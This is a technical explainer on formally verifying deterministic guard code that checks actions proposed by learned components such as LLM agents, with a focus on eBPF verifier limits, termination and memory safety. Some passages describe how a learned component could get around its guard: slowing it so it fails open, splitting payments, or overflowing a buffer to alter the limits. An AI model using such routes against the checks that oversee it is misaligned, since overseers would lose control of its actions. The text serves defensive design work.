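# Formal verification of small deterministic guard code around machine-learning components

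## What is guard code, and what does it mean to verify it?

Guard code is a small program that checks the actions a machine-learning component proposes before they are carried out. The component may be a neural network that steers a car or a language model that places orders. The guard applies fixed rules to each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or replaces it. Engineers write the guard by hand and keep it deterministic, so that the same proposal in the same circumstances always gets the same result. Formally verifying the guard means proving mathematically, before it runs, that it behaves as intended on every input it could receive.

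Verification focuses on the guard because proofs about the machine-learning component itself are much harder to get. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, attributes this mainly to the fact that data determine most of the component's behaviour, whereas a classical algorithm's behaviour is set by its instructions. A proof works through instructions. A trained network has instructions too, but they are mostly multiplications by weights that no engineer chose one by one, and for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody can write down exactly what the right output is. Rueß (2022) adds in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that safety engineering at the time covered only deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings. A guard is deterministic, so engineers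 can at least apply those methods to it.

Two terms recur throughout. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from training. The policy is the set of rules that say which actions the system may take in which states. (Machine-learning papers often use "policy" for the learned controller itself, which is nearly the opposite.)

### From proposal to action

In each round of a guarded system, the learned component proposes an action, such as a payment or a change of steering angle. The adapter, the code that turns the state of the outside world into facts the guard can read, fetches the facts the rules use, such as the total spent so far or the distance to the car ahead. The guard evaluates the policy on the proposal and the facts. If the policy permits the action, the system carries it out; otherwise it runs the fallback, a known and simpler behaviour that does not depend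 on the learned component. Then the facts change and the next round begins.

An operating-system kernel offers the simplest example. The kernel is the part of the operating system with full control of the machine, and ordinary programs act outside their own memory by sending it requests, called system calls. On Linux, a mechanism called seccomp-BPF lets software attach a filter to a process, and the filter examines each system call the process makes. Suppose the process runs shell commands written by a language model. When a command tries to open a network connection, the kernel passes the call's number and arguments to the filter. Depending on the result, the kernel either performs the call or returns an error, which is the fallback. The filter needs almost no adapter because the kernel already holds this information as numbers. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that such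 kernel mechanisms take constant time for each evaluation, and that the program they control cannot influence the evaluation.

*GURU* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a language-model agent in engineering and operations work. Learned agents propose, a rules engine decides, and a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm supplies the trusted alternative. Many products called guardrails work differently. *Towards an Agent Operating System* lists several that use language models to classify prompts and tool calls, which makes enforcement partly random. It attributes this choice to the lack of any formal policy language for natural-language text. That explanation is reasonable for a rule such as "be polite to customers", but it is weaker where the action already has a structured form. For example, a payment's amount is already a number when it reaches the bank's interface, so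 code can check it against a limit without a classifier.

In a vehicle, the learned component might propose a path for the next few seconds, and an adapter might supply the estimated positions of other road users and the road edge. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys the checks such systems make before executing a manoeuvre: the risk of a future collision, the space other vehicles could occupy, the road boundary, and whether a fallback manoeuvre would remain feasible. The fallback check has no real counterpart in the payment case, because a blocked payment leaves the account as it was, whereas a car at motorway speed cannot do nothing. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) sketches a hypothetical car that passes from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. A monitor may request the fallback before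 the road surface has been identified, so the fallback has to keep the car safe despite that uncertainty.

Some programs are placed where a guard would be but don't quite fit this definition. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) puts threshold rules around learned network controllers, with conditions such as "this measurement is above its 95th percentile in normal operation". The finished rules are deterministic, and someone could well prove that they halt. But an algorithm derived them from recorded behaviour, so there is no independent statement of what they should do to check them against. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a wrapper that, outside a designated set of states, lets the learned controller act if an estimate of its progress has improved by a set margin or if a random draw falls below a threshold. Otherwise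 the fallback acts. The wrapper can therefore decide differently in the same state on different occasions, so any claim about what it allows there has to be probabilistic.

### The reference monitor

The security side of this idea goes back to a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force feared a malicious user who was authorized to use the machine and could program it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach other programs, data or devices against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted kinds of access, such as read or write, in each cell.

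Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can change the rules. It must always be invoked, which later writers call complete mediation. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson (1972) explains in the study's companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, that "small enough" means someone must be able to prove the mechanism correct.

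GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, shows how the conditions interact. Its hardware confined each user's program to that program's own memory. Most of the operating system, however, ran with this check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism was between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions long, too long for anyone to analyse completely. Anderson concludes from such cases that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same conditions.

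A learned component can easily take the place of Anderson's malicious user, because the design doesn't rely on the user being honest or competent. But the reference monitor only refuses access and has no fallback, which is enough for protecting a file but not for controlling a moving machine.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers supplied the missing part in the 1990s, though attackers were not their main concern. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production, and the line manager did not want to risk another. The paper proposes the Simplex architecture, in which a new, untrusted controller runs the plant while a simple, trusted safety controller stands by. The plant's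 states are divided into operational states, mishap states in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states in between. Leaving the operational region triggers the safety controller. All communication between the untrusted controller and the rest of the system goes through the safety unit, so the design provides complete mediation.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited audiences to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software, and they report that the changes could improve control but never degrade it. This is a good demonstration, but it tested only the changes those audiences made.

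Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the logic with a sorting example. An engineer has verified bubble sort, which is slow, and also has a fast sorting program too complex to verify. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. When the fast program finishes, the same object checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or a timer expires before the fast program finishes, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct no matter what replaces the fast program, and Sha notes that a person could do the sorting.

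Control is harder than sorting, because often no one can tell whether a steering command is the correct one. Simplex instead checks whether a command might take the system outside the region where the safety controller can keep it stable. It rejects commands that might and accepts the rest. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope. Neither controller is a learned component. Later designs substituted learned components, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces this change through deep learning and reinforcement learning.

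Sha's conditions overlap with Anderson's. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must work despite them. Sha also requires the simple part to run on time, which Anderson's list omits but a physical system needs. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, explicitly join the two traditions by borrowing from the security kernel to build a small kernel that enforces safety rules, so that engineers can verify the kernel without having to verify the large application. Drawing the parts as separate boxes in a diagram does not prove that a system meets these conditions. *Certifiable State Integrity* points out that the safety case still has to examine the sensors, power supply, processors and memory that the parts share.

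### A guard on spending, and three things to prove about it

The running example is a guard for an agent that makes payments. The limit is 100, and the agent has already spent 60.

```
limit = 100
spent = 60

guard(amount):
    if spent + amount <= limit:
        spent = spent + amount
        return ALLOW
    return BLOCK
```

If the total is 60, a proposal to pay 30 would bring it to 90, so the guard allows the payment and records the new total. A proposal to pay 50 would bring the total to 110, so the guard blocks it and uses the fallback, which is to make no payment.

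Termination means that a program halts on every input. A guard that runs forever never returns an answer, and inside a kernel it can hang the whole machine. The spending guard has no loop, so termination looks easy to prove.

Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. If the spending guard also copied the payee's name into a 32-character space without checking the length, a longer name would overwrite adjacent memory, which might hold the value of `limit`. A guard with this flaw fails Anderson's condition on tampering, because the learned component could change the rules by proposing a payment to someone with a long name.

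Policy compliance means that whenever the guard allows an action, the policy permits that action in the current state. Unlike the other two properties, it needs a separate statement of what the guard is for. Here the statement might be that the total spent never exceeds 100. This is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every permitted step must preserve it. If `limit + amount` were typed in place of `spent + amount`, the guard would still halt and be memory-safe, but it would enforce the wrong rule, refusing every payment above zero.

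### Proof, testing and monitoring

Static verification proves a property for all of a program's inputs without running the program. Testing runs the program on some inputs and checks the results. If `spent` and `amount` in the spending guard are 32-bit numbers, there are 2^64 possible pairs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need nearly 600 years to test them all. A proof covers all the pairs at once by treating `spent` and `amount` as symbols. Anderson described the same limit of testing in the work of "tiger teams", the hired attackers who probed military computers for flaws. If a team fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown.

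A runtime monitor observes a program as it runs and reacts to its behavior. A guard is a runtime monitor of the learned component, so verifying a guard means applying static verification to a monitor. Having a monitor does not mean that a system has a proof, though the two are easy to confuse. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use machine-learned predictions, limits worst-case guarantees to safeguards with a specific rule and a theorem about that rule. Adding a circuit breaker or a fallback provides no such guarantee until someone proves one.

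### Why undecidability does not stand in the way

Two classical theorems seem to rule out program verification. The first is the undecidability of the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. No procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program halts. If such a procedure H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, then loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When D is given its own text, whatever H returns about D is wrong.

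Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Policy compliance is typically such a property. Memory safety concerns how a program runs more than what it outputs, but a similar argument covers it. If an illegal write is added to the end of an otherwise harmless program, the modified program is unsafe exactly when the original halts.

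The theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. They still allow a sound checker, which never accepts a program that lacks the property but may reject programs that have it. For example, a crude sound checker for termination would accept only programs in which no instruction jumps backwards and no function calls itself, directly or through others. Each run of an accepted program can only move forward through its text, so it must end. The checker rejects a loop that counts to ten, even though the loop halts, so the programmer has to write out the ten steps or use a more precise checker.

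The other solution is to restrict the language so that every program written in it halts. Some computations then become impossible to express, but this usually matters little for a guard, since comparisons, additions and table look-ups cover most of what a guard needs. The Linux kernel combines both approaches for eBPF, a restricted instruction set for small programs that run inside the kernel after it has checked them.

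The theorems still allow a person to prove something about one particular program. The person finds the argument, and a tool called a proof assistant confirms that it has no gaps by using a small kernel to check every step. This works for programs far beyond the reach of automatic checkers, but it takes a lot of human effort.

### What the proof of seL4 cost

The best-known example of how much work verification takes is seL4, a deliberately minimal operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) report using the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does what an abstract specification requires. The proof is some 200,000 lines long, roughly 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, about 11 of them on the proof of this particular kernel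 and the rest on tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years.

At the rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a system of 200,000 lines would take about 250 person-years. That assumes effort grows only in proportion to size, which is optimistic for code whose parts interact. Each line of a guard should take far less effort to verify than a line of a kernel, because a kernel manages pointers and interrupts, while the spending guard only adds two numbers and compares the sum with a third. Still, the estimate shows why Anderson made smallness a condition and why designers move as much as they can out of the guard. Even the seL4 proof did not cover the compiler, the assembly code or the hardware. They belonged to its trusted computing base, which is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

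### What the guard's proof leaves open

This arrangement is attractive because the proof does not refer to the learned component. The safety case is attached to the gate, so the owner can retrain or replace the component without arguing for safety again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft, calls this property separation. It contends that nobody had stated precisely when separation holds, and that one common way of certifying such systems breaks it.

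*Governed Individuation* (2026) gives a theorem of this kind for agents. It assumes, without proving, two of Anderson's conditions: the learned modules cannot write to the gate's code or policy, and every action passes through the gate. Under these assumptions, the probability that an agent ever exceeds its permissions during a run is at most the sum of three terms. This bound does not depend on the errors of the learned module that interprets past refusals. One of the terms, δ_impl, is the chance that an action bypasses the gate through a fault in the gate's implementation or in the trusted software beneath it. A proof about the guard's code can reduce this term, but not to zero, because the trusted computing base could still contain faults.

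Such a theorem does not show that the learned component chooses well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a runtime layer that is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, while the controller itself remains unverified. For example, if the agent with 40 left to spend puts all 40 into a train ticket for the wrong day, a correct spending guard will allow it.

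Even a useless guard can be proved compliant. For example, a guard that blocks every payment never lets the total exceed 100. The proof doesn't show whether a guard permits enough good actions. That depends partly on what the learned component tends to propose, which can be determined only by observation. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* therefore recommends that evaluators report how often the fallback runs and what is lost when the guard intervenes, as well as any violations.

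## Can a guard be proved to halt in time?

The spending guard halts because it has no loop, but most guards need at least one. A company might give its payment agent a list of n rules, such as "no payments to this account" or "no payment above 20 at night", and the guard would scan the list for a rule that forbids a proposed payment.

```
guard(payment):
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        if rule[i] forbids payment:
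            return BLOCK
        i = i + 1
    return ALLOW
```

To prove that a loop ends, computer scientists look for a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. In this guard, the quantity is n − i, the number of rules still to check. It starts at n and falls by one on each pass, and the loop stops when it reaches zero, so there are at most n passes.

The quantity has to be a whole number, or something that behaves like one, because a quantity that halves at each pass keeps falling but never reaches zero. The proof also has to describe the numbers the machine uses. Suppose `i` is an 8-bit number, whose largest value is 255, and the list has 300 rules. If no rule forbids the payment, `i` climbs to 255 and then wraps round to 0. This raises n − i from 45 back to 300, and the guard never halts.

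Nested loops need a slightly more complex quantity, such as a pair of numbers. If each rule has its own list of accounts, the proof can use the number of rules left and the number of accounts left in the current rule. Pairs are compared in dictionary order, by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. Moving to the next rule may raise the second number, but it lowers the first, so the pair still decreases, and no sequence of such pairs can decrease forever.

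### Languages in which every program halts

Finding a ranking function can take ingenuity, but a suitably restricted language makes the search unnecessary. The simplest restriction is to allow only loops of the form "for each item in this list", with the list fixed before the loop begins. The number of items left is then a ranking function for every loop.

A similar restriction on recursion lets a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input. To evaluate the rule "A and (B or C)", a guard evaluates A and then "B or C", and each call receives a shorter expression than its caller did. A policy language can also let each policy refer only to policies declared earlier in the file. Policy 7 may use only policies 1 to 6, so every reference leads to a lower number. This rules out circles in which "trusted payee" depends on "approved payment" and "approved payment" depends on "trusted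 payee".

*BeePL* (2025) presents a language for kernel extensions. Its termination lemma states that every well-typed expression reaches a value in finitely many steps, provided the program starts from a well-formed state. The proof covers each kind of expression in turn. For example, if an expression finishes in n steps, then evaluating it and allocating memory to hold its value takes n + 1.

A proof that a guard makes finitely many evaluations does not show that the number is small. In a chain of 40 policies where each one after the first consults the previous one twice, a naive evaluator would evaluate the first policy 2^39 times, or about 550 billion. That would take around nine minutes at a billion evaluations a second. An evaluator that stores each result needs only 40 evaluations, but the termination proof applies equally to both.

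### How the Linux verifier checks termination

eBPF has jump instructions, so a programmer can write an endless loop in it, and the kernel's checker, called the verifier, has to catch it when the program loads. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, describe its passes. The first builds a graph of which instructions can follow which, and rejects programs with unreachable instructions or with loops whose end it cannot determine. The second steps through every feasible path, keeping a range of possible values for each register (a storage slot in the processor) instead of a single value.

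At a branch, the verifier splits the range of values a register may hold. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a register that holds a value between 10 and 30 when the program tests whether it exceeds 20. The verifier follows one path with the range 10 to 20 and queues the other, with 21 to 30, for later. Twenty such branches in a row could produce about a million paths. To limit this, the verifier saves its state at chosen points. If a new path reaches one of these points and a state already verified there covers its own, the verifier stops exploring that path.

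The verifier also explores at most one million instructions, counted over all paths. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* gives the same figure, and *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports that loading fails with an error code when a program exceeds the limit. According to eBPF Docs, up to version 5.2 of the kernel, a program could have about 4,000 instructions and the verifier explored at most 128,000.

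The kernel documentation still gives a maximum length of 4,096 instructions for programs from unprivileged users. It also mentions limits on successive branches, nested function calls and saved states per instruction, but gives no numbers. Every program has at most 512 bytes of stack, the memory that holds a function's working data, and this limits nesting too. The documentation recommends loading a program to find out whether the verifier will accept it. It also guarantees that later kernels will accept any program that earlier ones accepted, so it makes sense to test a guard by loading it on the oldest kernel it has to support.

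eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes several changes in how the verifier treats loops. Before version 5.3 the verifier rejected every loop, so compilers wrote out the body once for each pass. Since then it has accepted bounded loops, but it checks each pass separately. A scan of 100 rules with 20 instructions per pass therefore uses at least 2,000 of the one million instructions allowed. If the guard reads n from a 16-bit field, the verifier has to check up to 65,535 passes, or about 1.3 million instructions, so it rejects the guard for exceeding the limit.

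The usual remedy is to cap the count, for instance by setting n to 100 whenever it is larger. But if the company has written 150 rules, the capped guard never checks the last 50 and allows payments that those rules forbid. The guard should instead block the payment when n exceeds 100.

Newer kernels let the verifier check a loop without walking through every pass. Version 5.17 added `bpf_loop`, a helper (a kernel function that eBPF programs may call) that runs a piece of the program up to about 8 million times. Because the helper does the counting, the verifier need not check each pass. Version 6.4 added iterators, which give the program one item at a time. The verifier checks both what happens when there is another item and what happens when there are none left. If getting another item leads back to the same point in an equivalent state, further passes can't produce anything new to check.

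That reasoning would apply equally well to an endless loop. The loop ends because the iterator's contract requires the iterator to eventually report that no items are left. The ranking function still exists, but it is now inside kernel code that the verifier trusts, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

Two out-of-date passages in the Linux kernel's own documentation conflict with these rules. *BPF Design Q&A* still treats safe support for loops as an open question, and the *eBPF verifier* page for version 6.17 still says that the verifier's first step disallows loops.

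### Verified programs that run for hours

An accepted program that calls no helpers can execute at most about a million instructions per run, because the verifier has covered every path it can take. *Re-thinking termination guarantee of eBPF* (Sahu, 2024) puts the longest such run at about one millisecond. This bound does not hold for programs that call helpers.

In *When BPF programs need to die*, Sahu and Williams give a very short program that the verifier accepts but that runs for about two minutes. It uses `bpf_loop` to call a function 1,000 times, and that function uses `bpf_loop` to print a line 100,000 times, for a total of 100 million lines. In his thesis, Sahu nested the loops more deeply and reached running times of hours. Only the small stack limited how deeply he could nest them.

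A long run is worse in the kernel than in an ordinary program. Sahu explains that Linux, outside its real-time configuration, runs eBPF programs with preemption off, so the scheduler cannot interrupt them to let other tasks use the processor. He attached a program to an empty system call. The program ran a loop whose number of passes it read from a user's memory at run time, and on each pass it wrote a random entry to a map, a data structure that eBPF programs share with other software. Throughput fell to zero calls a second. Uninstalling the program did not help, because that prevents new runs but does not stop the current one. A second program, with a fixed 1,000 writes, still allowed about 900 calls a second, and performance recovered almost as soon as he uninstalled it.

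Sahu considers administrators who install slow programs by accident. A guard must also allow for a learned component that may affect its running time. If the guard loops over the line items of a payment, an agent can slow it down by splitting one payment into a million items. The guard's author should set a bound on the loop that does not depend on the agent's proposal.

### Worst-case execution time

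A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a particular machine, over all inputs and all states the hardware might start in. Engineers who need a guarantee compute an upper bound on it. They first bound the number of passes through each loop. Then they bound the time for each stretch of code without jumps, allowing for the slowest behaviour of the processor's caches and pipeline. Finally they look for the path with the largest total. Suppose the rule scan makes at most 100 passes, each pass takes at most 50 nanoseconds, and the rest of the guard takes at most 200 nanoseconds. The bound is 100 × 50 + 200 = 5,200 nanoseconds. If the system needs an answer within 10,000 nanoseconds, the guard meets its deadline as long as nothing interrupts it.

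The hard part is establishing the 50-nanosecond figure. Reading a value from memory can take many times longer when the value is not in the cache, and an analysis that cannot rule out the slow case has to count it every time. The resulting bound is valid but can be far above the times that occur in practice, and it has to be recalculated for a different processor.

In *Enabling BPF Runtime policies for better BPF management*, Sahu and Williams (2023) propose a way to estimate eBPF running times that takes less work. The verifier already visits every branch, so they make it add up running times as it goes, and they measure the helpers separately. For a thesis, Sahu timed 31 helpers and tested the estimator on 13 sample programs. Every actual running time fell inside the predicted range, but for eight of the programs it was far below the top of the range. Some helpers took hundreds of times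 longer with some arguments than with others, and waiting on locks could add even more.

This estimate can screen out slow programs, but it does not prove that a guard meets a deadline, because a measured maximum is only the slowest run observed. Sahu also left out rare readings 100 to 400 times the usual worst case because he suspected that interrupts had caused them. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing helpers, but a guard with a deadline must meet it even when interrupts occur.

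### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer enforces a deadline at run time, so nobody has to prove the guard will meet it. The system starts the timer when it calls the guard and cancels it if the guard answers in time. If the timer expires first, the system stops the guard and proceeds without an answer. This works for any guard, including one whose loops nobody has analysed, but the timer must run independently of the guard and the system must be able to stop the guard safely. Rex, a framework for kernel extensions written in Rust, relies on such a timer.

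Alden (2025), in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, explains that the kernel cannot safely stop an eBPF program just by interrupting it, because the program may hold locks or other kernel resources. A lock that is never released can leave other programs waiting forever. Alden reports on patches by Juntong Deng that record which resources a program holds, so that the kernel could release them. The patches did not include the watchdog that would stop the program.

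Sahu and Williams prefer to make the program reach its normal exit sooner. Their method replaces the remaining helper calls with stubs that return an error at once, but keeps the calls that release resources. The verifier has already checked the paths a program takes when a helper fails, so the shortened run should stay safe. The method cannot shorten a helper call whose own kernel code is slow. Raj proposed the idea to kernel developers in April 2025 in *bpf: Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination*, when the timer-based trigger was still unwritten. A later patch by Sahu and Chintamaneni triggers the early exit from the kernel's existing detector for stalled processors, and needs at least one processor that is still free.

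The stubs can cause a guard to allow an action it should block. Suppose the spending guard keeps `spent` in a map and the system terminates it just before it looks up the total. The stub then returns nothing. The verifier requires the code to handle that case, but the programmer chooses how. If the code treats a missing total as "nothing spent yet", the terminated guard allows the payment, so the code has to return BLOCK when the total is missing.

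### Blocking or allowing after a missed deadline

When the spending guard misses its deadline, the system can either block the payment, which the agent can propose again later, or allow it unchecked, which avoids delaying business. Allowing it is dangerous even if missed deadlines are rare in normal use, because an agent that can slow the guard down can then bypass it at will. An unchecked payment also violates complete mediation and falls outside the proof of policy compliance, which covers only the answers the guard gives.

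Blocking payments when the guard doesn't answer in time preserves the policy, but it lets anyone who can slow the guard stop all payments. This is still usually the better choice for payments. An electronic lock on a fire exit, however, should open if its controller stops responding. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm, and the designer has to make it before the guard runs.

In a moving car, the deadline must also leave time for the fallback. If the car has to be braking within 200 milliseconds and the brakes take 50 to respond, the guard has at most 150. Sha's sorting example has the same constraint, because the timer must expire early enough for bubble sort to finish.

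The system must also discard late answers and account for anything the guard changed before it stopped. The spending guard adds the amount to `spent` before it returns ALLOW. If the timer expires between these two steps, the total includes a payment that was never made. The guard will then refuse some payments it should permit, but real spending stays within the limit. A guard that recorded payments only after the money had left could omit a payment from the total and later allow spending over the limit.

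### AKTS: verify once, then choose by number

A late scheduling decision is almost useless. The kernel's scheduler decides every few microseconds which task runs on which processor, while even a small language model needs milliseconds. Linux's sched_ext framework allows new schedulers to be loaded as eBPF programs. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write complete schedulers for this framework. Each candidate has to compile, pass the verifier and load before it can run. The framework also acts as a watchdog, since it can remove a scheduler that leaves tasks stalled and fall back to the kernel's default scheduler.

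*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) keeps compilation and verification out of the running system. Engineers write a library of scheduling programs, which the paper calls policies, and the verifier checks each one once, at load time. The kernel stores them in a numbered array. About every 100 milliseconds, the design has a language-model agent read workload measurements and write one integer to a map. At each scheduling event, a small dispatcher reads the integer and jumps to the program in that slot using a tail call, which hands control to another eBPF program and does not return. If the slot is empty or the number is out of range, the tail call fails and the dispatcher continues to its default, the kernel's ordinary choice of processor. In this report's terms, the dispatcher is the guard and the default is the fallback.

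In 200,000 trials on one machine running Linux 6.14, the median switch took 920 nanoseconds. Changing an ordinary kernel setting takes about as long, while compiling, verifying and reloading a new scheduler takes seconds to minutes. The 920 nanoseconds cover only writing the integer. The small model tested took a median of 13.5 milliseconds to choose it.

To test invalid choices, Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh pointed the dispatcher at a slot they had never filled. All 60,217 invocations fell through to the default, the workers finished their tasks, and the kernel logged no crash. In a separate run with a valid slot, all 64,160 invocations reached the chosen program. They had to count invocations on both paths because a failed tail call raises no error.

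In 16 of 48 decisions the model did not give a valid index, and once it answered "0.3". The empty-slot test does not quite cover that answer. The map holds integers, so some code outside the kernel must either discard "0.3" or convert it, and dropping the fraction would give 0, which is a valid slot. The kernel would still run only verified code, but the model would not have clearly chosen it.

With a stronger prompt, three models of up to 3 billion parameters always gave a valid index, but each gave the same one whether the load was high or low, so they were right half the time. In the workload test, switching retained 97% of the throughput-oriented scheduler's batch work, but an oracle that knew the right moment to switch made the choices. The experiments therefore support the claim about which code can run, but they don't show whether a language model can choose well. The paper describes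 but does not implement an in-kernel guard that would reset the slot without waiting for the agent. The verifier guarantees that each program in the library will halt, but not how soon, so one that loops through slow helpers could still miss a deadline of a few microseconds.

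## Can a guard be proved safe from memory errors and crashes?

A guard that always answers in time can still make memory errors. Most guards look up values in tables, and a look-up outside the table reads whatever is next to it in memory. Inside a kernel, such a read can crash the whole system.

Suppose the company sets a separate limit for each of 16 kinds of payment, such as travel or software. The guard keeps these limits in a table of 16 four-byte numbers, which takes 64 bytes. The agent's proposal includes a one-byte code for the kind of payment.

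```
guard(kind, amount):
    if kind > 15:
        return BLOCK
    if amount > limits[kind]:
        return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

A checker can prove the look-up safe by value-range analysis, which tracks the range of possible values, as the Linux verifier does for registers. At the start, `kind` can be any byte value from 0 to 255. The look-up reads 4 bytes at offset 4 × `kind`. Without the first test, the checker would reject the program, because the offset could reach 1,020 and the read could end at byte 1,024, past the table's end at byte 64.

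The test lets the program reach the look-up only if `kind` is between 0 and 15, which puts the offset between 0 and 60. The read ends at byte 64 at the latest, so the checker accepts it. If the programmer had typed `kind > 16`, the range would be 0 to 16, the read could end at byte 68, and the checker would reject the program. A tester would notice this mistake only by trying the value 16, and might still miss it, because reading 4 bytes too far often does no visible harm.

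Hamza, Zavalía and colleagues (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, write the condition as an inequality. If the offset lies between lb and ub, and the program reads or writes sz bytes in a region of a given size, the access is safe when

0 ≤ lb ≤ ub + sz ≤ size.

The left-hand part matters when numbers can be negative. If `kind` were a signed byte, −1 would pass the test, because it is not greater than 15. The range after the test would be −128 to 15, so the lowest offset would be −512 and the checker would reject the look-up.

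The method is sound as long as each range contains every value the variable can take. A range may also include impossible values, and these cause false alarms.

### When ranges are too coarse

Suppose a guard reads either 8 bytes at offset 56 of a 64-byte table or 32 bytes at offset 0, depending on an earlier branch. Both reads stay within the table. An analysis that merges the two paths into one set of ranges gets an offset of 0 to 56 and a length of 8 to 32. Those ranges include a 32-byte read at offset 56, which would end at byte 88, so the analysis rejects a safe program. The Linux verifier avoids this by following the two paths separately, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches.

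A similar problem arises when the size of the region is unknown until the program runs, as with a network message. The kernel gives an eBPF program pointers to the start and end of the message. Suppose a payment message has a header of s bytes, where s is between 0 and 4, followed by an 8-byte amount. The guard checks that start + s + 8 does not go past the end, then reads the amount at start + s.

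That is plainly safe, but an analysis with simple ranges can't prove it, as Hamza and colleagues show with similar code. The range for start + s + 8 runs from start + 8 to start + 12. When the test succeeds, the analysis establishes only that the smallest of these values fits, so the message has at least 8 bytes. But the range also allows the read to end at start + 12. The proof fails because the analysis doesn't track that the s in the test is the same number as the s in the read.

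Their tool, VeRefine, keeps s as a symbol. After the test, it records that start + s + 8 ≤ end, which is what the read requires. eBPF programs have only a few registers and constantly reuse them, so VeRefine also copies the recorded fact to an imaginary extra register, where it survives if the program overwrites the original register.

### Checking the bytecode

The Linux verifier analyses bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from the programmer's source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. As well as ranges, the verifier tracks whether each value is a pointer or a plain number, and how much memory a pointer may reach. It also checks that the program releases every lock it takes and stays within its stack.

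Almost the only checks left to run time are the ones the programmer wrote. If a message's length is unknown, the verifier requires the program to contain a bounds test and proves that the test is sufficient, rather than inserting one itself.

The verifier also rejects many safe programs. In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers made only to get safe programs past the verifier. The most common remedy, with 27 cases, was to split or simplify a program that exceeded one of the verifier's limits. BMC, a cache that answers requests inside the kernel, needed only two programs by design, but its developers had to split it into seven and cap the amount of data it could handle. Because the search started from keywords, the results show what kinds of problems developers have but not how often a typical program runs into them.

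In 22 cases, developers had to get the compiler to produce different bytecode. One of these came from Cilium, a networking project. The kernel declares a field as a 32-bit number, although it represents a pointer to the start of a packet. The compiler copied the field with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier classed the copy as a plain number and rejected its use as an address. The source code was correct, and the developers got it accepted by writing that step in assembly language.

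PREVAIL, the verifier used by eBPF for Windows, also works on bytecode but merges paths where they meet. In a loop, it repeats the analysis until the ranges stop growing, widening them if necessary so that the analysis ends. To make up for the lost detail, it tracks relations between every pair of variables, which takes a lot of computation. Hamza and colleagues ran it on 420 programs, many from industrial projects. It handled 401, in 0.51 seconds on average and 14.59 seconds at worst. The other 19 read a kind of variable that PREVAIL did not yet support.

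### Putting the proof in the types

VeRefine uses refinement types, which add a formula to an ordinary type such as "number" or "pointer". For example, a refinement type can describe "a pointer into the message at start + s, where s is between 0 and 4". The tool infers these types from the bytecode, so programmers don't have to write them. It proves that every memory access stays inside its region. It also proves that the program never stores a pointer where ordinary software could read it, since kernel addresses are useful to attackers.

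The types also serve as a certificate. A small checker could confirm them in one pass through the program by checking that the stated types at each instruction follow from the ones before. Inference, which takes a lot of code, could then run outside the kernel, leaving only the checker in the trusted computing base. VeRefine has no standalone checker yet, so this is still only a design. It also does not prove termination.

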